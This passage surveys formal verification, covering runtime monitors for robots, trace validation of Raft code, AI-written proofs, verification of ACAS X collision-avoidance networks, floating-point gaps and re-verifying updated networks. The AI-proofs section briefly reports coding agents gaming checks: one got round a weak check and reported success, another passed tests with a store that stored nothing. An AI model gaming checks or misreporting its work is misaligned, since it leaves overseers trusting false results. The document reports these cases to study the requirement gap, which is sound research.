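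### Deriving a monitor from a proved model

A refinement proof covers software, but the delivery robot's worn brakes make the physical machine differ from the model. ModelPlex, which Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon University presented in 2014, addresses that difference. It uses a proved model of both the controller and the physics to produce a monitor that compares the real system with the model at every step.

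The robot's rule for accelerating adds two distances. While speeding up for one control period ε, the robot covers εv + Aε²/2 and reaches the speed v + Aε, from which it needs (v + Aε)²/(2b) to stop. The sum is

v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv).

At 2 m/s, with the same brakes and acceleration as before, this again gives 1.31 m when the controller decides every tenth of a second. If it decided every half second, the robot would need 2.69 m.

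At each step, the monitor reads the distance and speed. It checks that no more than time ε has passed since the last reading, that the robot accelerated only if it had enough room, and that the model could have reached the new readings from the old ones. After braking for a time t, for example, the speed should be v − bt and the distance d − vt + bt²/2. ModelPlex derives these checks by proof, transforming the statement "the model has a run from the old readings to the new ones" step by step into arithmetic that a small processor can evaluate.

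By this theorem, the model's safety proof applies to the real run as long as the run began in a state the proof covers and the model allows every observed step. This is because the invariant held at the start, every step the model allows preserves it, and the monitor has confirmed that the model allows each step observed so far. The guarantee extends only to the latest reading.

Now suppose that the brakes have worn to 1 m/s², and the robot starts to brake from 2 m/s with 1 m left, the shortest distance the invariant allows. After a tenth of a second, the model predicts a speed of 1.8 m/s, but the sensor reads 1.9, so the monitor immediately raises the alarm. By then the robot has about 0.8 m left and needs 1.8 m to stop. It hits the obstacle despite the alarm because the brakes are already fully on.

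The monitor did not help because it can check only steps the robot actually takes. If the robot had braked hard in an empty corridor that morning, the same alarm would have sent it to the workshop. A scheduled test stop in clear space makes the monitor far more useful. Designers can also prove the robot safe for braking of 1.5 m/s² and raise the alarm when braking falls below 1.8 m/s². This requires an extra third of a metre of clearance at full speed, but gradual wear then triggers the alarm while the proof still applies. Neither measure helps if a brake cable snaps during an emergency stop.

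Sensor errors limit how small a change the monitor can detect. If each speed reading may be off by 0.02 m/s, the braking rate calculated over a tenth of a second may be off by 0.4 m/s², and over half a second by 0.08 m/s². To avoid constant false alarms, the model has to allow a range of braking rates, and a wider range hides more wear. The monitor can't detect some sensor errors at all. If the distance sensor always reads half a metre too much, both readings in each comparison are wrong by the same amount, so every step looks permitted and the robot stops half a metre too late.

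The monitor's formulas use real numbers, but a small processor calculates with fixed-width integers. VeriPhy, which Bohrer, Tan and colleagues presented in 2018, closes this gap with a chain of proofs in three theorem provers, from the model down to machine code. The compiled monitor keeps a lower and an upper bound for each quantity instead of a single rounded value, and it accepts a step only if the check succeeds for every value between those bounds. The team ran the result on an off-the-shelf ground robot.

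Once someone has a proved model, most of this work is automatic, though the arithmetic becomes much harder as the number of variables grows. Users still have to trust the sensors, the motors, the processor and the small core of each prover.

### Using the environment model twice

ModelPlex suits systems whose surroundings people can describe with equations of motion. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues applied a similar idea to programs that decide by reasoning about explicit beliefs and goals. A model checker for such a program has to supply the beliefs that the sensors might produce, and the cautious choice is to try every combination. In *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (2021), they study a cruise control with four beliefs: that accelerating is safe, that the car is at the speed limit, that the driver is accelerating, and that the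 driver is braking. That gives 16 combinations each time the program reads its sensors.

Assumptions about a system's surroundings reduce the work of verifying it. Ferrando and colleagues let engineers write these assumptions in a simple language, for example "the driver accelerates only when it is safe". A tool translates each list of assumptions into one formal expression. The model checker explores only the situations that the expression permits, and a runtime monitor reports any event that the expression does not permit. The proof and the monitor therefore always use the same assumptions.

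The cruise-control check covered 7,378 states in about 12 minutes without assumptions, and 2,947 states in four and a half minutes with two assumptions. In another experiment, with a simulation of NASA's Curiosity rover patrolling four points on Mars, the check ran out of memory without assumptions. With nine assumptions, it finished in 51 seconds after covering 10,438 states.

The team then broke the assumptions on purpose. They altered the cruise control so that it no longer overrode the driver. This version passed the check only because the model assumed that no driver accelerates in an unsafe situation. When they accelerated in an unsafe situation in the simulator, the car crashed, and the monitor logged the violation at the moment of acceleration. In the rover simulation, they made the camera mast fail to open. The monitor reported this only at the rover's next action. The assumption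 was that the next event would be a belief that the mast was open, so the monitor could report a violation only if a different event followed.

The cruise control's other assumption was that the driver accelerates at some point before the car reaches the speed limit. That looks false in ordinary use, since the program is meant to accelerate to the limit by itself. The monitor would report a violation on the first trip where it did so. An assumption that makes a check faster can easily be wrong, and without a monitor the error might go unnoticed.

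The monitor adds little overhead, taking about half a millisecond per event for the cruise control and 0.68 milliseconds for the rover, with almost no extra memory. The time per event did not grow in either case over recordings of 500 events, and the team argues that the expression cannot grow on longer runs. The method assumes that the program's beliefs correctly reflect what the sensors detect. If the camera software wrongly reports that the road is clear, neither the program nor its monitor will detect the error.

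### Comparing recorded runs with a specification

Many production systems are too large for a refinement proof, or were finished long before anyone wrote a specification. Trace validation is a less demanding alternative. Engineers add logging to the program, run it, and give the log to a model checker together with the specification, usually written in TLA+. The checker searches for a run of the specification that matches the log line by line, trying possible values for any variables the log omits. If no run matches, it reports the first line it could not match, and people then work out whether the error is in the code, the specification or the logging.

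*Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2025), by Howard, Kuppe and colleagues, describes work at Microsoft on a C++ framework that keeps copies of a ledger consistent across several servers and underlies the Azure Confidential Ledger service. The team wrote TLA+ specifications, model-checked them, and compared the program's logs with them. They found six subtle bugs in the design and the code before any affected the live service. In one, a leading server could treat a negative reply from another server as progress towards agreement. In another, a server could retire from the group too early. The project's automatic tests now include the log comparison, so it is repeated as the code changes, a safeguard the Remote Agent project lacked.

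Bugs in Raft implementations show why such checks are needed. Raft is a widely used method for keeping copies of data consistent across servers, with a published TLA+ specification and a detailed guide for programmers. Lim and colleagues at Antithesis, a company that sells automated testing, report that they found bugs in every Raft implementation they tested. They tested without trace validation, by running three servers in a simulated network that kept failing, sending them random commands, and checking whether all three carried out the same commands in the same order.

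One of the bugs they describe, in a program called HashiCorp Raft, shows how code departs from a proved design. Raft divides time into numbered terms, and each term may have only one leader. The bug needs three servers, A, B and C:

1. The link between A and B fails. C votes for A in term 7 and then for B in term 8, but its vote for A arrives late.
2. B becomes leader for term 8. A then receives the old vote and becomes leader for term 7, which is harmless as long as A labels its entries with a 7.
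3. A receives a command from a client and prepares to record it.
4. Just before A writes the entry, a message from B reaches it. A handles such messages in a separate thread to save time, and this thread changes A's stored term to 8.
5. A writes the entry with the label 8 and sends it out. B may put a different entry in the same position with the same label, and the servers no longer hold the same data.

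The specification treats the handling of each message as one indivisible step, so this sequence cannot occur in it. It also allows only the elected leader of term 8 to create entries for term 8. A log that recorded A's entry would match no run of the specification, so trace validation would catch the bug, but only if the race happened during a logged run. The tests therefore need to provoke rare timings, as the simulated network did.

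It could not have detected another HashiCorp bug, which involved snapshots. When a server has fallen far behind, the leader sends it a snapshot of the current state, and the Raft paper requires the server to discard old entries that conflict with it. HashiCorp's code kept them, so the server rejected the next update, received another snapshot, and repeated this indefinitely. Lim notes that Raft's TLA+ specification does not cover snapshots, so there would have been nothing in it to compare with a log of this behaviour.

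### When AI writes the proofs

Refinement proofs took so much effort that they were long limited to small, critical programs. In 2026 AI systems sharply reduced that effort. A proof checker such as Lean or Rocq accepts a proof only if every step is valid, so it does not matter who or what wrote the proof. People can review the specification instead of the proof.

In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that its model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the verification company Theorem. These libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned the tests into specifications covering all inputs within stated limits, and proved that the code meets them. The proofs total 180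 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (2026).

The work also found errors that testing had missed for years. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software") mentions one in an image decoder that appears only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. Claude repaired errors and then proved the repaired versions correct. Similar work took the seL4 team up to two person-years for a single change. Claude's proofs cover single-threaded programs for RISC-V processors in a modelled Linux environment, so they would not cover a race between threads like the one in HashiCorp Raft.

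In November, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reported proofs by Google DeepMind's agents about the machine code of Signal's encryption protocol. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, but readers have to check only the specifications and the description of the processor that the proofs rely on, which total about 26,000 lines. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that the work took four weeks and that such tasks have historically taken expert teams years. To test the specifications, the researchers put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the code, and in both cases the system proved that the copy was insecure. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the proofs cover only a small program built around the one-to-one messaging in Signal's library,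 not the whole library.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) gives the most direct figure for cost. Its team used coding agents to write and verify security software in SPARK, a programming language designed for proof, and estimates from its own project that the cost of this level of assurance fell by a factor of roughly 20 to 40. The paper also lists defects that survived proof. One encoder was correct for only one of the settings it was supposed to support. A routine for deriving keys had two items in the wrong order but passed every check by the prover, because nobody had specified the order. In another case, an agent got round a weak check and reported success.

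These failures are examples of the requirement gap. In September 2026, Krentsel and colleagues argued in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* that making proofs easier to produce closes neither this gap nor the reality gap. They describe a developer or an AI agent revising a program until a test suite or a prover accepts it. The requirements and the model are inputs to this process, so revising the program does not correct them.

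They give an example from their own work, in which an agent had to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves values and returns them on request. The agent made it six times as fast, and the new version passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored anything. The benchmark used predictable values, so the program simply recalculated them on request. The requirements omitted that the store must keep whatever clients give it, and the test environment omitted arbitrary values. Correcting one of these omissions would not have corrected the other. A faster and more persistent agent is more likely to find such an omission.

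Krentsel and colleagues also give an example of a requirement that people discover only in use. Someone might realise that refunds need human approval only after an agent has paid out a four-figure refund. They doubt that anyone can certify that the reality gap is closed either, because a complete list of the conditions that matter would amount to a perfect model of the world.

The argument rests on collected cases and reasoning, so it does not show how large the gaps are in a given system. For some properties the requirement gap is small. Almost everyone agrees that an image decoder should not write outside its own memory, which is one reason crash-freedom was a good target for 123 libraries at once. The requirement is much harder to state for a robot that shares a corridor with people.

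Krentsel and colleagues propose a second, slower process around the first, in which people watch the deployed system, limit the harm when it misbehaves, and use what they learn to correct the requirements, the model or the tests. The agents then prove the program again. The researchers expect that as proofs become easier to produce, the limiting factors will be human judgement about what the system should do and realistic evaluation of the conditions it will meet. An AI system might redo the delivery robot's proof for a braking rate of 1 m/s² within hours, but the new proof would apply to the robot only if someone had measured its brakes.

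## What can be proved about a neural network once it is installed?

The programs in the previous section followed written rules. A neural network's behaviour comes instead from its weights, which a training program adjusts until the outputs look right. There are no written rules to compare with a specification, so a proof has to start from the weights. ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems for aircraft, is the best example of what such proofs can do, because researchers have examined nearly every step between its theory and the arithmetic of the computer that runs it.

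The Federal Aviation Administration began developing ACAS X to succeed TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on large passenger aircraft. The airliner version takes its advice from a huge table of scores. The drone version, ACAS Xu, also started from a large table, which researchers compressed into neural networks.

### Checking a table with geometry

ACAS X for airliners gives only vertical advice, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". To build the table, the designers attached a large penalty to a collision and a small one to each piece of advice, since advice disrupts pilots. They counted it as a collision when two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, which aviation engineers call a near mid-air collision. A computer then worked out which advice had the best expected result in each situation.

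A table of optimised scores contains no reasons that anyone could check. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, therefore worked out independently when each piece of advice is safe, proved the result, and compared the table with it. They assumed that:

- both aircraft fly in straight lines as seen from above, and the other aircraft, the intruder, also keeps a constant vertical speed;
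- the system knows all positions and speeds exactly;
- the pilot starts to comply within a fixed delay, at most 5 seconds for most advice, and then accelerates vertically at no less than a quarter of gravity.

Take an instruction to climb, and suppose for simplicity that the pilot reacts at once. Let r be the horizontal distance in feet, c the closing speed, and h the intruder's height above the pilot's aircraft. Let H(t) be the least height the aircraft can have gained on the intruder after t seconds if the pilot obeys. The instruction is safe if, at every t from now on,

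|r − ct| > 500 or H(t) − h > 100.

The condition holds when the aircraft are far enough apart horizontally or the pilot's aircraft is far enough above the intruder. While the climb rate is increasing, H(t) = vt + at²/2, where v is the starting climb rate relative to the intruder and a is a quarter of gravity. After that, H(t) increases linearly. A pilot who climbs harder than necessary ends up higher, so the condition covers every pilot who obeys.

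Jeannin and colleagues used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that move continuously, to prove that no collision happens as long as every piece of advice meets its condition, however often the advice changes. They also proved that the condition is equivalent to a longer formula without t, so a computer could check each table entry by arithmetic instead of simulating the future.

They then checked all 648,591,384,375 points in the table. With a 3-second pilot delay, the table's advice failed the condition at 2.3% of the points even though other advice would have met it. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) also counts the points that no advice could resolve, such as those where two aircraft are already too close to manoeuvre. For the same delay, it reports about 15 billion points with avoidable failures and 11.6 billion unresolvable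 ones, which leaves about 96% where the table's advice was provably safe.

In one failure, the pilot's aircraft is climbing at 50 ft/s. The intruder is 1,200 ft higher, descending at 50 ft/s, and 4,000 ft away horizontally, closing at 180 ft/s. If neither pilot reacts, the aircraft pass after about 22 seconds, roughly 1,000 ft apart vertically. The table's advice is "do not climb". The pilot levels off, which takes about 6 seconds and another 155 ft of height. After about 19 seconds the aircraft are 500 ft apart horizontally and the intruder is only about 73 ft higher, so the advice has caused a collision. Jeannin and colleagues traced this mainly to poor estimates of horizontal timing in the table, and the ACAS X developers began improving them.

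Both papers stress that a mismatch between the table and the proof does not always mean a collision, because the condition is sufficient for safety but not necessary. The 2015 comparison also assumed that the pilot follows one piece of advice forever, but ACAS X can issue new advice every second. When the 2016 comparison allowed for one follow-up piece of advice, the avoidable failures fell from about 15 billion to 278 million for the same delay.

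The comparison can also miss dangers. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between table points, and the best advice in the middle of a cell may not be the best at any of its corners. Jeannin and colleagues therefore call their comparison a thorough test of the table but not a verification.

Real intruder aircraft turn and change their climb rate. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, dropped the earlier assumption that intruders fly in a straight line and treated the encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently. They proved that under suitable starting conditions the pilot always has some manoeuvre that avoids a collision, whatever the intruder does within set limits. This covers many more encounters, but the guarantee is weaker than in the earlier proofs, where any response that followed the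 system's advice was safe. The pilot now has to choose a manoeuvre that works.

### Bounding the output of a network

ACAS Xu advises a drone to turn left or right, at 1.5 degrees per second (weak) or 3 degrees per second (strong), or not to turn. It uses 45 neural networks, which took up about a thousandth of the space of the table they replaced. There is one network for each combination of the previous advice and nine values of the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers. Its inputs are the distance to the intruder, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores each of the five options, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

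These networks have only five inputs, but each input can take so many values that a useful proof has to cover a whole region of inputs at once. Most verifiers do this by calculating limits on the neurons' outputs. A typical neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

Suppose a network has one input x, the angle to the intruder, scaled so that −1 is far left and 1 is far right. It has two neurons, p = max(0, x) and q = max(0, −x), and its output is y = p + q. The property to prove is that y never exceeds 1.5.

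The simplest method tracks the range of each quantity. As x runs from −1 to 1, p and q each lie between 0 and 1, so the method bounds their sum between 0 and 2. This bound is too loose to prove the property, but it does not disprove it either. The sum never reaches 2, because p reaches 1 only when x = 1 and q reaches 1 only when x = −1.

Verifiers have two ways to tighten it:

- **Split the region.** If x is between −1 and 0, then p = 0 and y is at most 1. If x is between 0 and 1, then q = 0 and y is again at most 1. Together the two cases prove the property.
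- **Keep track of x.** On the whole region, p is at most (x + 1)/2 and q is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding them gives y ≤ 1, because x cancels out.

Splitting always gives an answer eventually for networks of this type, but the number of cases can double with each neuron that could be on or off, so 300 such neurons can produce up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. The problem is NP-complete in general, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast on every network. The strongest current tools calculate limits in terms of the inputs, as in the second method, and split only where those limits are too loose.

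Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues presented in 2017, was the first verifier to make progress on the ACAS Xu networks. It extended the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear inequalities, to handle neurons that switch off, and it considered the on and off cases separately only when it had to. Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties that the networks should have. One was that if the intruder is straight ahead and coming closer, the network commands a turn. Reluplex proved this for 42 of the 45 networks. Its runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

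Checking the same ten properties is now routine. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that they make up 186 questions in the annual competition for such tools, and that three tools answered all of them within the limit of 116 seconds per question. The tools proved that the property held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47. A counterexample here is an input for which the network does not do what its designers expected, which may or may not lead to a collision.

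### Searching backwards from a collision

ACAS Xu issues a new command every second. Each command changes the aircraft's position, which determines the next command. Engineers call this a closed loop. A proof that the network commands a turn now covers only that output, so it doesn't show what happens next.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the whole loop. They made assumptions that favour the system: perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight, and a drone that follows advice immediately and exactly. Starting from every possible encounter and following it forwards would have been very expensive, so they started from the collisions and worked back:

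1. They divided all collision states into 1,267,200 blocks according to position, speed, heading, previous advice and whether the aircraft were already at the same altitude.
2. For each block, they calculated exactly where the two aircraft must have been one second earlier, given the advice the drone was following.
3. They rounded those earlier states to a grid and ran the networks at each grid point. They kept only the states in which the network would really have given that advice.
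4. They repeated the last two steps from the states they had kept. If none remained, no flight could lead to that block. If the search reached a state where the aircraft were more than 60,760 ft apart, which is outside the system's range, they had a complete path from an ordinary start to a collision.

Rounding keeps the number of network runs finite, but the search then examines a modified system that rounds the state before each decision. Bak and Tran therefore replayed every suspicious path on the original networks. If a replay was safe, they made the grid finer and tried again. They proved that this procedure eventually either shows the rounded system to be safe or finds a real collision in the original one.

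The search found collisions in the original system within a minute. In one, the drone was already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path. In another, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, as the angle to the intruder passed from −180 to 180 degrees. These angles are the same direction, but the network receives them as numbers at opposite ends of the scale. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause.

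Many of the collisions involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, so they tried to prove safety only for fast drones. Drone speeds ranged from 100 to 1,200 ft/s. They proved safety between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s by checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. They found another collision in the original system at 964 ft/s when they checked speeds between 950 and 1,000 ft/s.

The proof for fast drones applies only to the system with rounding. Bak and Tran suggest that building the rounding into the drone, which would make the network behave like a large lookup table, could be a route to certification. The proof also rules out collisions only at one-second intervals. Two aircraft flying head-on at 1,200 ft/s each would cross the 1,000-foot danger circle in less than half a second, so the proof could miss a collision between two checks. Bak and Tran say known techniques could extend the analysis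 to continuous time.

Simulation would have been misleading about which speeds are dangerous. Bak and Tran also simulated 150 million random encounters in which the aircraft were approaching the same altitude. Only about one in 20 million ended in a collision, and in none of those was the drone flying faster than 343 ft/s.

Researchers had been proving single-output properties of these networks for five years, so the collisions are evidence that a list of such proofs does not amount to a proof of safety. The networks came from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, so the collisions do not show faults in later versions.

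### The order of a sum

Both kinds of analysis still leave out the arithmetic of the machine. Computers usually store fractions and very large numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The common 64-bit format keeps 53 binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2⁵³, but just above that only the even ones. Consider the sum

2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³.

When the computer evaluates 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right, it cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1, so it rounds the sum to 2⁵³. Subtracting 2⁵³ then leaves 0. If it calculates 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 instead, it gets the right answer, 1.

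A neuron may add up thousands of terms, and a graphics processor splits the work among many units. The order of the additions depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs in the batch. The same weights and input can therefore give slightly different outputs on different machines, and sometimes between runs on one machine.

Verifiers generally treat the network as a mathematical function of real numbers. Some allow for rounding in their own calculations, so the bounds they compute contain the exact answer. But *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that those bounds may not contain the answer the installed network gives. For example, the exact sum of 512 ones, 2⁵³ and −2⁵³ is 512, and a computer that adds the terms in that order also gets 512. If the installed network instead adds 2⁵³, then the ones, then −2⁵³, each 1 is lost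 to rounding and the result is 0. A verifier that follows the original order calculates a range around 512 that excludes 0.

To show that this matters in practice, Szász and colleagues hid such sums in a network that recognises handwritten digits with 98.11% accuracy. The result decided whether the network worked normally or gave wrong answers. One pair of networks reacted to the number format, 32-bit or 64-bit, and three others reacted to the order of addition. They ran the three order-sensitive networks in eight combinations of hardware, software library and batch size, and gave all the networks to eight verifiers in ten configurations.

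| What set off the wrong answers | Set off in | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | the targeted format | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easy to detect | 5 of 8 environments | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder | 1 of 8 environments | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 0 of 8 environments | 10 of 10 |

Triggering the hidden behaviour reduced accuracy to 0.11%. On a graphics processor running the PyTorch library, the easiest of the order-sensitive networks failed when it processed one image at a time but worked normally when it processed ten at a time.

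Szász and colleagues built these networks to deceive verifiers, so the results do not indicate how often an ordinary network would violate a property proved about it. In an ordinary network the differences are usually tiny and matter only when the proof succeeded by a small margin. The risk is greater if the weights come from an untrusted source, who can hide behaviour that no tested verifier would find.

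They discuss several remedies but did not build any. Covering every possible order of operations seems to need too much computation, because they suspect that finding the order that gives the largest or smallest result is NP-hard. A more realistic option is to fix the order, number format and rounding on the installed machine, and have the verifier follow the same steps. Another is fixed-point arithmetic, where engineers can limit the rounding error in advance. Bak and Tran's method of running the network on every rounded input also avoids the problem, if the drone's computer gives the same outputs as the computer used for the proof.

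Other researchers want to verify the network's program code instead of its mathematical description. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests whether general software verifiers can do this, after earlier attempts had mixed results. Its opening example is SoftSign, a function that some networks apply to each neuron's sum. Mathematically, SoftSign never decreases as its input grows, but in 32-bit arithmetic it sometimes does. A proof that assumes it never decreases could therefore be wrong about the code.

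The competition's organisers face the same difficulty. They check each counterexample by running the network in one fixed version of a standard library. If the output breaks the property only within a margin of one ten-thousandth, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers do not mark other tools wrong because of it. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that no rule of this kind can settle borderline cases for every implementation.

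### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The best tool in the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main part. The difficulty depends on the size of the network, but also on how large a region of inputs the property covers. Some of the results were:

| Network | Parameters | What the property covers | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers with safety certificates | 1,000 to 4,000 | Every state in a bounded range | 12 of 12 |
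| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ranges of all five inputs | 186 of 186 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Small changes to one image | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | Small changes to one image | 178 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one and all pixels of one image | 18 of 18 |

For an image classifier, a typical proof shows that no change below a certain size alters the label the network gives to one particular picture. The 18 proofs for VGG-16 are impressive for a network of that size, but they do not apply to the next picture the camera takes. They also show only that the label stays the same, not that it is correct. For a network with only a few inputs, like those in ACAS Xu, a proof can cover every situation within the stated input ranges. All of these proofs hold for one set of weights, so they no longer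 apply after further training.

Verifiers can also handle some closed loops if engineers build the equations of motion into the network. The safety certificates in the table are networks that mark which states of a machine count as safe. The verifier checks that every state marked safe in the range obeys the safety constraint and leads, one step later, to another state marked safe. This is the same argument as the delivery robot's invariant, so it covers runs of any length. Six of the 12 certificates passed and six failed. The machines had only two to six state variables, and the proofs hold only if the equations of motion are right.

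Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are much harder to verify. The competition used two small image transformers with two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN proved in 123 of 200 cases that changing each pixel by at most 1/255 could not alter the label. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but there are two reasons to doubt that result. The people who set the questions had removed cases with known counterexamples, so a tool that answered "proved" every time would have got the same score. ACT also gave ten answers on other networks that the organisers counted as errors.

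Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. One gave 955 such answers, many because of a bug introduced at the last minute, and α,β-CROWN gave one. Vibecheck, which came second, gave none, although its developers produced it in two months, mostly by having Claude write the code. One long-term goal, according to Ladner and colleagues, is to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check, so that users have to take less on trust.

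Work on language models has barely begun by comparison. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested whether tiny changes to the numbers that encode the text could change the next word predicted by GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. At one size of change, the method certified 40% of 50 samples using a safety factor of 2. With a factor of 1.5 it certified 54%, but some of those certificates were false. The larger factor produced no false certificates in the tests, which is evidence that it works but not a proof.

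## Can an update be proved safe before it is installed?

A proof about a neural network is a calculation with its weights, so it applies only to those weights. Take the previous section's network y = p + q, with p = max(0, x) and q = max(0, −x), which must keep y at or below 1.5 for x between −1 and 1. Suppose further training changes this to y = 1.4p + q. The requirement still holds, but the old proof doesn't show it, because it used a weight of 1 on p. If training gives y = 1.6p + q instead, the output reaches 1.6 at x = 1 and the requirement fails. The old proof can't be used to distinguish the safe update from the unsafe one.

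Before installing an update, engineers can verify the new network, reusing parts of the old proof to save time. Or they can prove in advance that a whole range of weights is safe, and keep all later learning inside that range. Verification is harder for systems that rewrite their own code, because they may rewrite the part that checks the proofs.

### Verifying again with less work

Programmers usually change a few lines at a time, so a verification tool can often recheck only what the change affects. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* that this rarely works for neural networks, because most updates alter weights in several layers at once. However, the way the verifier divided the problem into cases does tend to carry over to the updated network.

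For the small network with y = 1.4p + q, a verifier that starts from scratch needs three calculations. It gets a bound of 2.4 for the whole region, which is too loose, and then bounds of 1 and 1.4 for the two halves. A verifier that reuses the split at zero from the old proof can skip the first calculation. It still does the other two with the new weights, so its proof is as reliable as one from scratch, even if reusing a poor split wastes time.

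Ugare and colleagues built IVAN, a tool that reuses the proof for an old network to verify its updated version, and it works on networks with thousands of neurons. IVAN stores the tree of cases from the old proof, drops the splits that hardly tightened the bounds, and favours the kinds of split that worked well. In the paper's worked example, verifying the updated network takes nine calculations from scratch, five if the verifier starts from the old cases, and three if IVAN first drops the unhelpful splits. On one hard problem for a network that reads handwritten digits, IVAN cut the verification time from 75.5 seconds to 1.7.

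They also worked out when the old cases are certain to be enough. Suppose the old proof kept the output at least m away from its limit, and the list of values entering the last layer never has a length above η. If only the last layer's weights change, and the change has size at most

m / η,

the old cases still prove the property. In the small network, the old bound was 1 and the limit is 1.5, so m is 0.5. In each case one neuron is off and the other is at most 1, so η is 1. The output weights can therefore move by up to 0.5, which allows 1.4 and excludes 1.6.

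Larger changes have no such guarantee, and reuse may then make verification slower. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues measured this in *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* with a second tool, Olive, which also reuses old cases. The table gives the speed of both tools relative to verifying from scratch, so a value below 1 means reuse took longer.

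| Update | Networks and tool | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|
| Round weights to 16 bits | ACAS Xu, IVAN | 9.5 |
| Round weights to 8 bits | ACAS Xu, IVAN | 3.1 |
| Round weights to 16 or 8 bits | Five image classifiers, IVAN | 1.25 to 4.4 |
| Change every weight at random by 2% | Same five, IVAN | 1.3 to 2.0 |
| Change every weight at random by 10% | Same five, IVAN | 0.57 to 1.05 |
| Remove 0.1% to 3% of the weights | Two larger image classifiers, Olive | 2.1 to 3.4 |
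| Remove 7% of the weights | Same two, Olive | 0.07 and 0.13 |
| Remove 12% of the weights | Same two, Olive | 0.02 and 0.03 |

In the last row, reuse is 30 to 50 times slower than starting again. The old cases no longer suit the new network, so the verifier begins with a long list of unhelpful splits. The size of change at which reuse becomes slower depends on the network. On two small digit classifiers, Olive was still faster than starting again after the classifiers lost 12% of their weights. Ugare and colleagues add that even their random change of 2% alters a network more than practical updates such as rounding or fine-tuning (a short round of further training) usually do.

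Unlike IVAN, Olive starts with the cases most likely to contain a counterexample. It stops when it finds one, which makes it much faster than IVAN at rejecting updates that break the property. When the property still holds, the two are about equally fast. Quick rejections are useful for a system that proposes many updates, because it can keep its old weights and try again.

Verifying each new version also involves many questions, such as one for every test image, and verifiers can share work among them. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that records combinations of on and off neurons that cannot occur, then reuses them for narrower questions about the same network. This made verification up to 1.9 times as fast. The records become invalid when the weights change, because the weights determine which combinations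 are possible. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) studies a method in which a verifier proves that a whole box of values halfway through the network is safe, so any later question whose values fall inside the box needs no more work. With fixed settings, this nearly doubled the speed on some networks and slowed others by up to 14%. Choosing the settings automatically made verification only 1.13 times as fast, on average, as using fixed ones.

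Another approach compares the two versions directly. If a verifier proves that their outputs never differ by more than 0.1, and the old output never exceeded 1.4, then the new output never exceeds 1.5. *Revisiting Differential Verification* develops this method for networks that engineers shrink and retrain after validating them. The method suits updates meant to preserve behaviour, but it is much less useful when an update is supposed to teach the system something, since the outputs then have to change.

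All these methods can start only once the update is finished, and they work only on networks that a verifier can handle. A robot that learned every night would need a verifier running every night and a plan for when the verifier reached no answer in time.

### Proving a whole region of weights safe

The alternative is to prove safety before the system learns. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) replaces each weight with an interval, so one proof covers every network whose weights lie within the intervals. Wider intervals allow larger updates but loosen the bounds on the network's output, and at some width the proof fails.

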